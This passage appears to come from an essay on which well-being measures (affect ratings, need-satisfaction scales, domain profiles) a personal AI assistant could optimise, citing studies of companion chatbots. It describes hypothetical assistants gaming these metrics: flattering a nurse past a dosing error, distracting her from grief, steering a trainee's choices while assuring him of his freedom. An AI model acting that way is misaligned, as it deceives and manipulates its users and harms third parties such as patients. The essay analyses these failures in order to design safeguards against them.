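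The same pattern appeared in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13. Duration correlated at only 0.03 with how bad patients later judged the whole procedure to be, while the peak-end average correlated at 0.67.

Memory can even lead people to choose more pain. Thirty-two volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. For 21 of them, the pain eased during the extra 30 seconds from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. When asked which trial they would repeat, 17 of those 21 chose the longer one. If their pain at 60 seconds was also their worst, their peak-end average was 8.5 for the short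 trial and about 6.5 for the long one, even though the long trial included all the pain of the short one plus 30 more seconds of it.

These episodes were brief, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain. Kahneman and colleagues accept that the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, so we can't assume that people judge a marriage by its best week and its last. Still, the experiments suggest that an assistant asking "How was your day?" at bedtime could raise the answer by arranging a pleasant last ten minutes. Doctors did something similar in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. They left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a random half of the patients. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the procedure as less bad.

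The doctors had a good reason, because patients who remember a colonoscopy as less unpleasant may be more willing to have another when they need it. This points to a weakness in the case for counting only moments. Kahneman and Riis cite a study of holidays in which remembered enjoyment, not the enjoyment reported at the time, predicted whether people wanted to repeat the trip. In the same chapter, Kahneman withdraws his earlier claim that people's evaluations of their lives are merely flawed indicators of objective happiness. People care deeply about the story of their lives, and Kahneman and Riis recommend measuring experience and evaluation separately.

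### From a buzzing phone to a daily total

In experience sampling, a device prompts people at random moments of the day to note what they are doing and how they feel. This relies very little on memory but keeps interrupting people. In the day reconstruction method (DRM), people instead divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each one. *DRM Documentation* (2004) recommends putting the diary and the later questions in separate envelopes, because people who know the questions in advance may choose different episodes. The original version took 45 to 75 minutes. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* (Ayuso-Mateos, Miret and colleagues, 2013) tested a version for large surveys that takes at most 15 minutes, mainly because it asks about only part of the day.

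The most common affect questionnaire is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), with ten positive and ten negative emotions and a separate score for each set. Its positive items lean toward energy and enthusiasm, so someone dozing contentedly in a deckchair would not score especially high. (Cultures also differ in how much they prize excitement over calm.)

*National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) scores a day by multiplying the average feeling in each episode by its length and adding up the results. Suppose a nurse rates her feelings from −3 to +3. If she goes out with friends, she spends an hour on crowded buses at −1 and two hours with them at +2.5, for a total of 4. If she spends the three hours at home, chatting with her assistant and half watching a series at +1.5, the total is 4.5. An assistant that maximised the evening's total would advise her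 to stay in.

Kahneman and colleagues derive this kind of sum from three axioms. Adding neutral time changes nothing, improving any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole. The last axiom is the most demanding, because it means that the order of feelings doesn't matter. The order of events can still affect the total by changing how each event feels. A long walk feels different after a morning of tennis, but the ratings during the walk already include that. Similarly, the benefits of the nurse's friendships would appear in her ratings next month, when a friend drives her to hospital. One evening's score leaves out those later ratings, which also belong in the total.

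Adding ratings also assumes that a step from −1 to 0 is worth as much as a step from 1 to 2. Raw PANAS scores give only an order. *Rasch Analysis and Interval‐Level Scaling of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule* (Adu, 2026) uses data from Germany, Ghana, India and New Zealand to convert them to a scale with equal steps. Krueger and colleagues reduce the problem with the U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. It only requires people to rank their own feelings at a given moment. However, it counts an hour of mild irritation the same as an hour of despair, so an assistant could lower the index by clearing up small annoyances without relieving despair. The nurse should still stay in according to the U-index, because a third of her evening out is unpleasant and none of her evening at home is.

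Kahneman and Riis also consider asking people whether they want the present moment to continue or to stop. They find this measure appealing because it covers both sensory pleasure and deep absorption. But it would be a dangerous target for a personal AI, because an app that people can't stop using would score very well on it.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

Asking often makes the average rating more precise. If the nurse's feelings vary from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the prompts are far enough apart to be independent, the average of six random prompts in a day has a standard error of about 0.6, and the average of a week's 42 prompts about 0.2. But averaging reduces only random error. If praise from the assistant adds half a point to every rating, the average will be half a point too high however many prompts there are.

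Whether a reconstructed day matches a day sampled live is less certain. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* describes a comparison by Dockray and colleagues, in which the two methods' results for 94 working women correlated at 0.58 to 0.90 after correction for error. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* used both methods on the same moments and found that agreement varied considerably with the focus of the analysis. *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis, notes that the few later studies have not confirmed that the methods are equivalent. A developer who needs to know which half hour did the user good should probably use live sampling.

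Pleasant and unpleasant feelings are also partly independent. Ayuso-Mateos and colleagues interviewed 47,222 adults in China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Spain, and found correlations between positive and negative affect from −0.37 in Mexico to −0.75 in South Africa. If they were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be close to −1. Net affect, which is positive affect minus negative affect, therefore loses information. A woman about to give a speech at her sister's wedding may be both thrilled and terrified, yet her net affect could be the same as when she is waiting for a bus and feeling little.

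In all seven countries the ratings fell into the same two groups, which supports configural invariance. Their reliability was adequate, from 0.77 to 0.91 for negative affect and from 0.70 to 0.89 for positive. This isn't enough to show that Ghanaians, who reported some of the best feelings, really feel better than Indians, who reported less positive ones. *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* notes that researchers have tested affect scales across countries less often than life satisfaction scales. It describes a study of 21 European countries that reached approximate scalar invariance, but only after cutting each scale to three items. In *Measurement invariance and differential item functioning*, Parra-Gaete, Vinueza-Cabezas and Bourgeat-Salazar (2025) gave the PANAS to 918 young Ecuadorians and had to drop the word "alert", probably because people there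 understood it differently.

One finding does support asking people about their experience as it happens. Hervás and Vázquez (2013), in *Construction and validation of a measure of integrative well-being in seven languages*, cite a study by Oishi in which European Americans reported higher well-being than Asian Americans in retrospect but not in the moment. Some of the cultural difference in well-being scores may therefore come from asking people to look back.

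### Reading mood without asking

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously measure how much pleasure a person felt. Kahneman and Riis hoped for a portable device that would read the balance of good and bad feeling from electrical activity at the front of the brain. A personal AI already has a cruder substitute in the user's messages and voice, which it can analyse without interrupting the user.

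Messages can reveal things that people don't report. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a study of chatbot users in which just under 12 per cent gave companionship as their main motive, but more than 80 per cent of the chats they donated revolved around emotional needs. Someone who answers "fine" whenever they are asked how they feel may still write at length about a divorce.

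But the nurse's messages are a biased sample of her life. She may write nothing during her best hours, because her phone is in her coat. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 300,000 messages and found more emotional content from people who typed than from people who spoke, perhaps because typing is more private. If the nurse switched from typing to talking, her inferred mood could change even if her actual mood didn't. Fang and colleagues also saw signs that chatbots and people who typed matched each other in how much they disclosed. If people match tone as well, an assistant could raise a text-based mood score just by writing more cheerfully.

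### The experience machine

The nurse's evening at home resembles a small, voluntary version of Nozick's experience machine. Hedonism implies that two lives with the same feelings are equally good for the people who live them, even if only one contains real friends. Most people who hear about the machine think the life with real friends is better, and if they are right, something besides feeling matters.

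Hedonists can reply that people refuse to plug into the experience machine simply because they dislike giving up the life they have. Many who would refuse might also hesitate to unplug if they learned that they had been in the machine all along and that their real life was one they knew nothing about. That would be strange if contact with reality were what they cared about most. Hedonists can also reply that people think of the children they would abandon, which is a reason not to plug in but doesn't show that the machine would be bad for the person who does. And if people get most pleasure when they aim at something other than pleasure, we should expect them to care about real friends and projects even if hedonism is true.

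These replies weaken the machine argument against hedonism. They are much less help to someone choosing an optimisation target, because an affect-maximising assistant would still have no reason to respect the refusal. The last reply also assumes that caring about real friends is the best route to pleasure, which is true only as long as nothing easier feels as good. Developers of AI companions are trying to build such an alternative. The basic worry also arises outside science fiction. Hervás and Vázquez point out that a person in a manic episode may report extremely positive feelings while being unable to function normally from day to day.

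Kahneman and colleagues make a narrower claim than Bentham did. Their theory applies where people have already made a separate value judgement that experience is what matters. That judgement is easy to make about pain during a colonoscopy but much harder about a friendship.

### Managing a nurse's mood

Suppose the nurse's father died in March, and in June she has an exam for a post in intensive care. Her assistant asks her six times a day how she feels and has instructions to raise the average of her answers.

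The easiest way for an AI to raise a student's ratings of how she feels is to flatter her. Suppose she sends it a practice answer that contains a dosing error. Pointing out the error will lower her next rating, while praising her clear reasoning will raise it, and both remarks may be true. She needs the correction, and so do her future patients, whose feelings aren't counted in her score.

Distracting her is nearly as easy. Around nine in the evening she tends to look through her father's photographs and cry. If the assistant suggests a quiz show at ten to nine, her ratings will rise for as long as she keeps watching. A hedonist can object that grief she puts off may come back worse, in which case the quiz show would lower her lifetime total. But if it doesn't, and she gets through the year in good spirits having barely mourned, a hedonist has to say that nothing went wrong, and many people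 who loved a parent would disagree.

Two hours of practice questions a night for the exam feel bad. A life satisfaction score would at least rise when she passed and thought about what she had achieved. An affect score would rise only to the extent that she felt better from hour to hour afterwards, and intensive care may well be more stressful than her present job. An assistant optimising the affect score therefore has good reason to ask whether she really needs to take the exam.

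Measures of conflict can be distorted too. While developing their questionnaire, Hervás and Vázquez asked people whether certain things had happened the day before, including "I had an argument with someone". Concrete events are harder to fake than moods, but an assistant can prevent them. It could draft such soothing messages from a user to her brother about their father's house that the two avoid arguing but don't settle who will live there.

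Developers could watch for this sort of mood management by checking whether her ratings fall on bad days, such as the anniversary of the funeral or a day when she fails a mock exam or argues with her brother. If they don't, she may be unusually resilient. But if they used to fall on such days and stopped soon after she began using the assistant, someone should investigate the cause.

However, the assistant may improve her evenings most reliably by keeping her company itself, and researchers have begun to test how such company affects people.

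### Two four-week trials

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

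People spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day against 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. At equal usage, both voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though these advantages shrank with heavier use. Yet the text chatbot was the most supportive, with classifiers labelling 47 per cent of its messages empathetic, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did.

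Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but so did time spent with other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, the season could have caused these changes instead. The most worrying result is that people who talked to the chatbot longer ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This result is also the hardest to interpret, because the study didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, and people who are becoming lonelier may talk to chatbots more.

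In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's warmth instead. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. Kirk's team used one to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and acted as though it cared about the relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy. Some participants' chatbots remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference.

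The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Mood right after talking (points) | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (points) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (points) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
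| Social health after four weeks (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

The immediate appeal also faded. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, and the improvement in mood shrank as well. Over the month, people grew sadder at parting even as they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, which psychologists also see in addiction. They classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would add one person to this group.

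"Dependency" may be too strong a word for that group. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some of it may have been the ordinary sadness of a goodbye. The finding about emotional health is firmer. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit or harm from four weeks of extra warmth was very small for the average participant. A developer who compared the versions by mood after each chat would still have chosen a warm one. Thumbs-up ratings are also given soon after a chat. A moderate level of warmth was the most appealing, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below it.

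The comfort can still be real. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and better than watching YouTube. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person worked better than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The longer-term evidence is mostly observational. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports the result as a possible vicious circle, in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier.

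*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people stop using AI for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the gap widened as the experiment went on. A developer who relied on mood ratings after each conversation would have missed this, because people who have stopped talking to an assistant don't give any ratings.

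## The case for basic psychological needs

Psychologists who study needs would say that people need certain kinds of experience, and that a life without them goes badly even if it feels fine for a while. A sailor living on ship's biscuit may enjoy every meal and still get scurvy, because his body needs vitamin C whether or not he misses it. Similarly, someone can spend a pleasant evening with a chatbot and still be lonely when it ends, so on this view her mood that evening is the wrong thing to measure.

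The American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed the most famous list of needs in 1943. It runs from food and other bodily needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualisation, which means becoming everything one can be. Maslow thought that each need starts to occupy people once they have mostly met the ones before it, but he didn't mean the order to be strict. He guessed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an average citizen might have met 85 per cent of their bodily needs, 50 per cent of their need for love and 10 per cent of their need for self-actualisation. If the order held, an assistant would at least know which needs to address first. For example, it would help someone pay the rent before helping them make friends.

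*Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (Tay and Diener, 2011) tested Maslow's idea on Gallup survey data from 60,865 people in 123 countries. Respondents reported, for example, whether they had gone without food, felt safe walking alone, had someone to count on in trouble, had learned something the day before and had chosen how to spend their time. In every region, people who had met more of their needs reported better lives. Food and shelter were most closely related to people's evaluations of their lives, and friendship and respect to pleasant feelings. People who lacked basic necessities, respect or autonomy reported more unpleasant feelings.

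Maslow's order was a poor guide to what helps. The link between each need and well-being was largely the same whether or not people had met their other needs, so friends seem to be worth having even when people are hungry. Tay and Diener also found that people rated their lives more highly when others in their society had their needs met, even after accounting for how well their own needs were met. An assistant that serves one person can do very little about the needs of everyone else.

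These results suggest a reason to measure needs directly. An assistant that optimised answers to the ladder question would concentrate on money, and one that optimised pleasant feeling would concentrate on company, because the two outcomes are most sensitive to different needs. A profile of needs would show a shortage of either money or company.

### Nutrients rather than wishes

The most developed modern account is self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan founded. Its list of needs is much shorter than Maslow's: autonomy (feeling that one acts willingly), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling close to and connected with others). Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) distinguish basic needs from ordinary desires, which vary widely between people. They count a desire as a basic need only if satisfying it is essential for well-being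 and frustrating it makes people more likely to become passive, defensive or unwell.

The theory also distinguishes an unmet need from one that somebody blocks. A man who spends Saturday alone because his friends are away has an unmet need for company. If he is alone because his friends asked him not to come to their party, they have blocked that need, and the theory predicts more serious harm.

*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) introduced the standard questionnaire, the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale. People rate 24 items from 1 (completely untrue) to 5 (completely true). For each need, four items measure satisfaction and four measure frustration.

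| Need | A satisfaction item | A frustration item |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want" | "I feel pressured to do too many things" |
| Competence | "I feel I can successfully complete difficult tasks" | "I feel insecure about my abilities" |
| Relatedness | "I feel close and connected with other people who are important to me" | "I feel the relationships I have are just superficial" |

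The scale has no items on food, housing or safety. An assistant that optimised only for the scale would have no direct reason to chase a landlord about damp, although Tay and Diener's results suggest that these needs matter a great deal to how people judge their lives.

The theory's boldest claim, and its most useful one for a personal AI, is that people benefit from having these needs met even if they don't care about them. An assistant could raise the engineer's life satisfaction by talking him out of his ambitions. But if the theory is right, a lonely person who was talked out of wanting friends would still be harmed by not having them. Autonomy is also one of the needs, so an assistant that nagged people into better lives should score lower for the nagging.

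Chen and colleagues tested the claim twice. In a study of 683 Belgian and Chinese adolescents, they asked how important each need was, then checked whether its importance changed the link between satisfying the need and well-being. None of the three interaction coefficients (0.01, 0.05 and −0.02) was significant. In a study of 1,051 students from Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, they asked how much people wanted more of each experience. The interaction coefficients for satisfaction (0.07, −0.04 and 0.01) were again not significant.

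This support is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone in these studies rejected a need. Average importance ratings in the adolescents' study ranged from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5. Answers about wanting more satisfaction varied more widely, but they measured something other than importance, since students whose needs went unmet wanted more and those who had plenty wanted less. Chen and colleagues point to separate evidence that people who avoid close attachments still benefit from feeling accepted. They also suggest that people who go without something for a long time may stop valuing it. If so, an assistant that asked its users which needs mattered to them could get the least useful answers from those who were worst off.

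### What the 24 answers measure

The scale predicts other measures of well-being fairly well. In the four-country study, overall need satisfaction had a coefficient of 0.51 for life satisfaction and 0.73 for vitality, the feeling of being alive and energetic. Overall need frustration had a coefficient of 0.60 for depressive symptoms. Chen and colleagues adjusted these figures for age, gender, family income and people's satisfaction with their health and finances. When they entered the needs separately, autonomy predicted life satisfaction most strongly (0.42, against 0.23 for relatedness and no significant effect for competence), and competence predicted vitality most strongly.

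It is less clear that satisfaction and frustration are separate. In the same model the two correlated at −0.84, which is close to being opposite ends of one scale. Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023) analysed eight samples and concluded that the questionnaire probably does not measure need frustration at all. Its satisfaction items are all worded favourably and its frustration items unfavourably. Some people agree with nearly anything, and others avoid saying anything bad about themselves, so the two kinds of item would form separate clusters even if they measured the same thing. Murphy and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences between the two scores. FORRT's replication atlas lists Payne and Schimmack's successful 2025 replication of the study.

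The man told to stay away from the party is still in a different position from the man whose friends are on holiday, but the questionnaire may not distinguish between them. A developer who planned to maximise satisfaction and use frustration as an independent alarm would probably be measuring the same thing twice. He should still keep both kinds of item, because a user who agrees with everything then scores near the middle instead of at the top.

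The scores also leave little room to show improvement. American students averaged 4.22 out of 5 on relatedness satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 0.69 and an internal consistency of 0.83. That implies a standard error of about 0.4 points in the difference between two scores, so an average student's score would have to rise by about 0.8, to the top of the scale, before we could be reasonably sure that anything had changed. The questionnaire could therefore detect a decline in her relationships much more easily than an improvement.

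People can also have enough of a nutrient. Once a sailor has enough lemons to prevent scurvy, more lemons give him no further protection. Chen and colleagues' results leave open whether autonomy works the same way, because they fitted straight lines and so assumed that each extra point of autonomy brings the same benefit.

### The same needs in 32 countries

Chen and colleagues began with 42 possible items and removed those that worked differently in different countries. They selected the items on half of the sample and tested the result on the other half, which is good practice. The final scale reached metric invariance across the four countries, so researchers can compare how strongly needs relate to well-being in Lima and in Beijing. They can't use that result to conclude that Peruvian students, who scored 4.24 on autonomy, have more of it than Chinese students, who scored 3.42. With fewer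 than 150 people per country in each half, the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the scale on a far larger sample of 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. They report partial to strong (scalar) invariance across countries, languages, genders and sexual orientations. This evidence is about as good as that for life satisfaction, and the sample isn't limited to students. However, the data come from the International Sex Survey, and people who volunteer to answer questions about their sex lives may be unusually open about other things too. The sample is large enough to test the questionnaire's structure, but we can't use it to estimate average need satisfaction in a country such as Colombia.

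It also doesn't answer Murphy and colleagues' objection. The six-part structure held across all those languages, but an artefact of mixing favourable and unfavourable statements would probably appear in all of them too.

The theory's founders, Deci and Ryan, also took part in much of this work. Both co-wrote the four-country study, and Ryan co-wrote Marsh, Ryan and colleagues (2025), which extended the scale's validation to 1,950 Australian school leaders. Their involvement makes independent criticism more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the results.

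### Whether meeting a need improves a life

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. The students rated how well their needs were met and their well-being in the same questionnaire, so a good mood could have raised both ratings. Happy people may also find it easier to make friends.

Following people over time removes some of these doubts. Chen and colleagues cite diary research in which people's well-being rose and fell with their need satisfaction from day to day, which can't be due to fixed differences in personality. They also cite a six-month study in which need frustration, though not low satisfaction, predicted an increase in bulimic symptoms. (If Murphy's team is right about the wording of the scale, that contrast needs another look.)

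Experiments are rarer. Sheldon, Abad and colleagues (2010), in *Persistent pursuit of need-satisfying goals leads to increased happiness*, randomly assigned students to goals that served autonomy, competence or relatedness, or to goals that would improve their circumstances, and followed them for six months. Students who kept working at need-related goals became happier, while those who worked at their circumstances showed no such gain. This is encouraging, but persistence was not randomised, and students who were already becoming happier may have found it easier to persist.

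An older experiment is more troubling for anyone building an assistant, because it suggests that meeting a need for a while and then withdrawing the source can leave people worse off. Companies often change or discontinue assistants. In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, some only knew when to expect them, and others got visits at random or none at all. Residents who could choose or predict the visits did better, and about equally well, so choice may have added little. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up over the next few years, after the visits had ended, the residents who had done better had declined, while the others had stayed much as they were. There were only about forty residents, so the result is fragile.

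### Autonomy in Beijing and Lima

Critics have long suspected that psychologists have mistaken autonomy, a Western value, for a human need. In a 1999 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave children puzzles. White American children did best when they picked the puzzle themselves, while Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had picked it. Oishi and colleagues found the same year that satisfaction with oneself and one's freedom predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic countries than elsewhere. If self-direction matters less in some places, a global assistant that always pushed people to decide for themselves would be imposing one culture's habits on others.

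Self-determination theorists reply that autonomy means willingness, not independence. A daughter who gladly follows her mother's advice acts autonomously, while a son whose parents insist that he manage on his own may be independent without wanting to be. Chen and colleagues cite studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that separated willingness from independence statistically, and report that willingness was more closely related to well-being than independent decision-making was.

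The data mostly support the reply. Autonomy had much the same relationship with well-being in all four countries, two of which (China and Peru) score low on individualism. Church and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being*, using students from eight countries, including Japan, Malaysia and Venezuela. Asian students reported less need satisfaction on average, but it predicted overall well-being to a similar degree in all eight countries.

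Part of the critics' objection still stands, however. Chen and colleagues removed items including "I feel free to do things my own way" and one about having a real say, because these two worked differently in Chinese, where they may suggest independence. The scale therefore passes partly because it no longer measures the kind of autonomy in dispute. That is fair if the theory always meant willingness, but the evidence then covers only willingness, and only among urban university students. Chen and colleagues themselves call for tests among poorer and less educated people. An earlier three-item autonomy scale had a reliability of just 0.47 among the Chinese adolescents, which shows how hard the concept is to measure.

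If willing dependence counts as autonomy, as it does under the theory's definition, a person who happily lets software run his life can get the highest possible score for autonomy. This matters more for assistants than for mothers.

### A trainee in a new city

A hypothetical trainee solicitor, aged 25, has just moved to Leeds. He drafts contracts badly, knows nobody, and must choose a department by spring. His AI assistant has instructions to raise his average score on the 24 items, with the frustration items reverse-scored.

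It can make him feel capable by improving his drafts before anyone sees them. His supervisor corrects them much less, and he starts to agree that he can complete difficult tasks. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, show what may happen to his skill. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or only their notes and textbooks. All the students then sat an exam without help.

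| Practised with | Practice score, compared with notes and textbooks | Exam score, compared with notes and textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127 per cent higher | No significant difference |

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those who had used the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better. So a questionnaire about felt competence would have missed the harm in the first group and shown a benefit that didn't exist in the second.

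The experiment covered a few sessions at one school, with a model from 2023. A more basic objection is that the trainee will have an assistant for the rest of his career, so he may really be competent, as an accountant with a spreadsheet is. That is reasonable for formatting a contract, but weaker for judging whether a clause protects the client, because he needs that skill to notice when the assistant is wrong. The scale can't distinguish these cases, because an item like "I feel capable at what I do" doesn't specify whether he is doing it alone.

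The assistant can address the need for relatedness by being good company. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after each conversation throughout a week, largely because they felt heard, and underestimated how much it helped. But connection to an assistant may not substitute for connection to people. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the *Nature Human Behaviour* study that Stanford HAI describes, reports on 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters.

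People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being (coefficient 0.27), while those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being at the same intensity (−0.48). Well-being rose by about 0.30 with each step in intensity among people who used them for other reasons, but hardly rose among companionship users. Companionship users who disclosed more about themselves reported lower well-being still. In the chats with the most disclosure, 61 per cent of the content concerned emotional distress and 18 per cent suicidal thoughts. People with a good network of friends and family reported much higher well-being (0.51), and companionship use did not measurably make up for lacking one.

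The study surveyed users only once, so it does not show that companion chatbots made anyone unhappy. Unhappy people may seek them out and confide in them more. The team measured companionship in two other ways, from users' descriptions of the relationship and from the donated chats. Both were again associated with lower well-being, but the patterns for intensity and disclosure did not clearly reappear. The intensity measure may also make the chatbots look better than they are, because it included pride in using them.

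Longer studies point in a similar direction. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research led by Aalto University over two years, which suggests that companions comfort people at first but can draw them away from human relationships. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, people who read about talking to an emotionally intelligent chatbot rated their personal well-being higher and their social well-being lower. They only imagined the conversation, so this is weaker evidence than the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people's social health was about the same after a month of real conversations with a warm chatbot as with a cold one.

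The trainee's relatedness score could rise even if he never counted the assistant as a friend. One frustration item is "I feel excluded from the group I want to belong to". He could stop agreeing with it because the other trainees had invited him to the pub, or because he no longer wanted to join them. According to the theory, he would still need company in the second case, but his answer would count as an improvement.

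Autonomy is the easiest of the three to fake. In *Evocation of freedom and compliance* (2000), Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had a stranger ask people in France for bus money. About 10 per cent gave some, but nearly half did when the stranger added that they were free to accept or refuse. The experiment was small and the request trivial, but reminding people of their freedom made them more likely to do what the stranger wanted.

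An assistant could use this when the trainee chooses a department. It could describe property law first and most warmly, leave out the one department with a difficult manager, and remind him that the decision is entirely his. He would probably feel that the decision reflected what he really wanted, and he would feel less pressure because the assistant had done all the reading. If his answer to "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations" still lowered his score, the assistant could suggest that he stop ringing his grandmother every Sunday.

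### Adding a test of skill or contact

The obvious remedy is to check feelings against outside evidence. Once a month, the trainee could draft a clause without help, and a solicitor could mark it without knowing whether the trainee had used an assistant that month. For relatedness, developers could record how often he sees people, or ask a friend.

The assistant is much less likely to choose a trick if it works toward the lower of the two results than if it works toward their average. In the crude example from earlier, one action in a thousand was a trick that scored 20 and did nothing for the person. If the assistant works toward the average of a feeling score and a test score, a trick that inflates only one of them still adds 10 points to the average and is usually the highest-scoring action. If it works toward the lower score, a trick has to inflate both. Suppose one action in a thousand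 inflates the feeling score, one in a thousand inflates the test score, and the two are unrelated. Then only one in a million inflates both, and the chance of finding one among 10,000 actions is about 1 per cent, whereas finding a trick was close to certain with the feeling score alone.

The trainee's sense of competence and his monthly test score won't stay unrelated for long under an optimiser, though. The assistant could raise both by drilling him on the kinds of clause that come up in the test, and he would then feel capable and pass without being much better at law. Varying the test helps, but makes his scores harder to compare from month to month. Contact with other people is even harder to measure, because an hour in a café counts the same whether he and a colleague talked about their families or both looked at their phones. The assistant could fill his diary with such hours. A friend's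 opinion would be better evidence than a count, but it takes the friend's time and gives a company information about someone who never signed up.

For autonomy, the nearest thing to a drafting exam may be to randomise which option the assistant mentions first. It could do this over a year of small decisions and record which option he picks. If he takes the first option in 18 cases out of 20, either he doesn't care much about these decisions or the assistant is making them for him. If he kept taking the first option on important choices, that would be a reason to worry, even if he said he felt free. But nobody would want an assistant to shuffle its advice about whether to leave a marriage, so the test is best suited to small decisions, where steering matters least.

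Checks can also damage what they are meant to protect. A trainee who sits an exam every month, reports on his friendships and knows that software is recording his choices may well agree more strongly that he feels "pressured to do too many things", and his answer would be accurate.

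## The case for a profile of several domains

A trainee who feels free, capable and close to his friends may still be ill, in debt or unkind to his mother. If these things also affect how well his life is going, a measure should cover more than three needs and show each part separately. Suppose two people average 7 out of 10. One scores 7 for everything. The other, a baker whose shop is about to fail, scores 8 for happiness, health, purpose, character and friendships, but 2 for finances. An assistant that saw only the averages would have no reason to treat them differently, although only the baker needs a debt adviser.

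Supporters of profiles hold that a good life has several parts and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". By that definition, the baker isn't flourishing, no matter how high her average score is.

### Ryff, Seligman and VanderWeele

In 1989 the psychologist Carol Ryff published an influential list of six dimensions of well-being: self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, environmental mastery (managing one's daily affairs), purpose in life and personal growth. Her idea of autonomy is closer to independence than to the willingness that Deci and Ryan mean by the word. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them". Center of Inquiry's *The Ryff Scales of Psychological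 Well-Being* describes versions with 84 and 54 questions, which is a lot to answer every month.

In 2011 Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, proposed five elements of well-being whose initials spell PERMA: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement can be measured by asking "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" The five elements don't include physical health, money or moral character.

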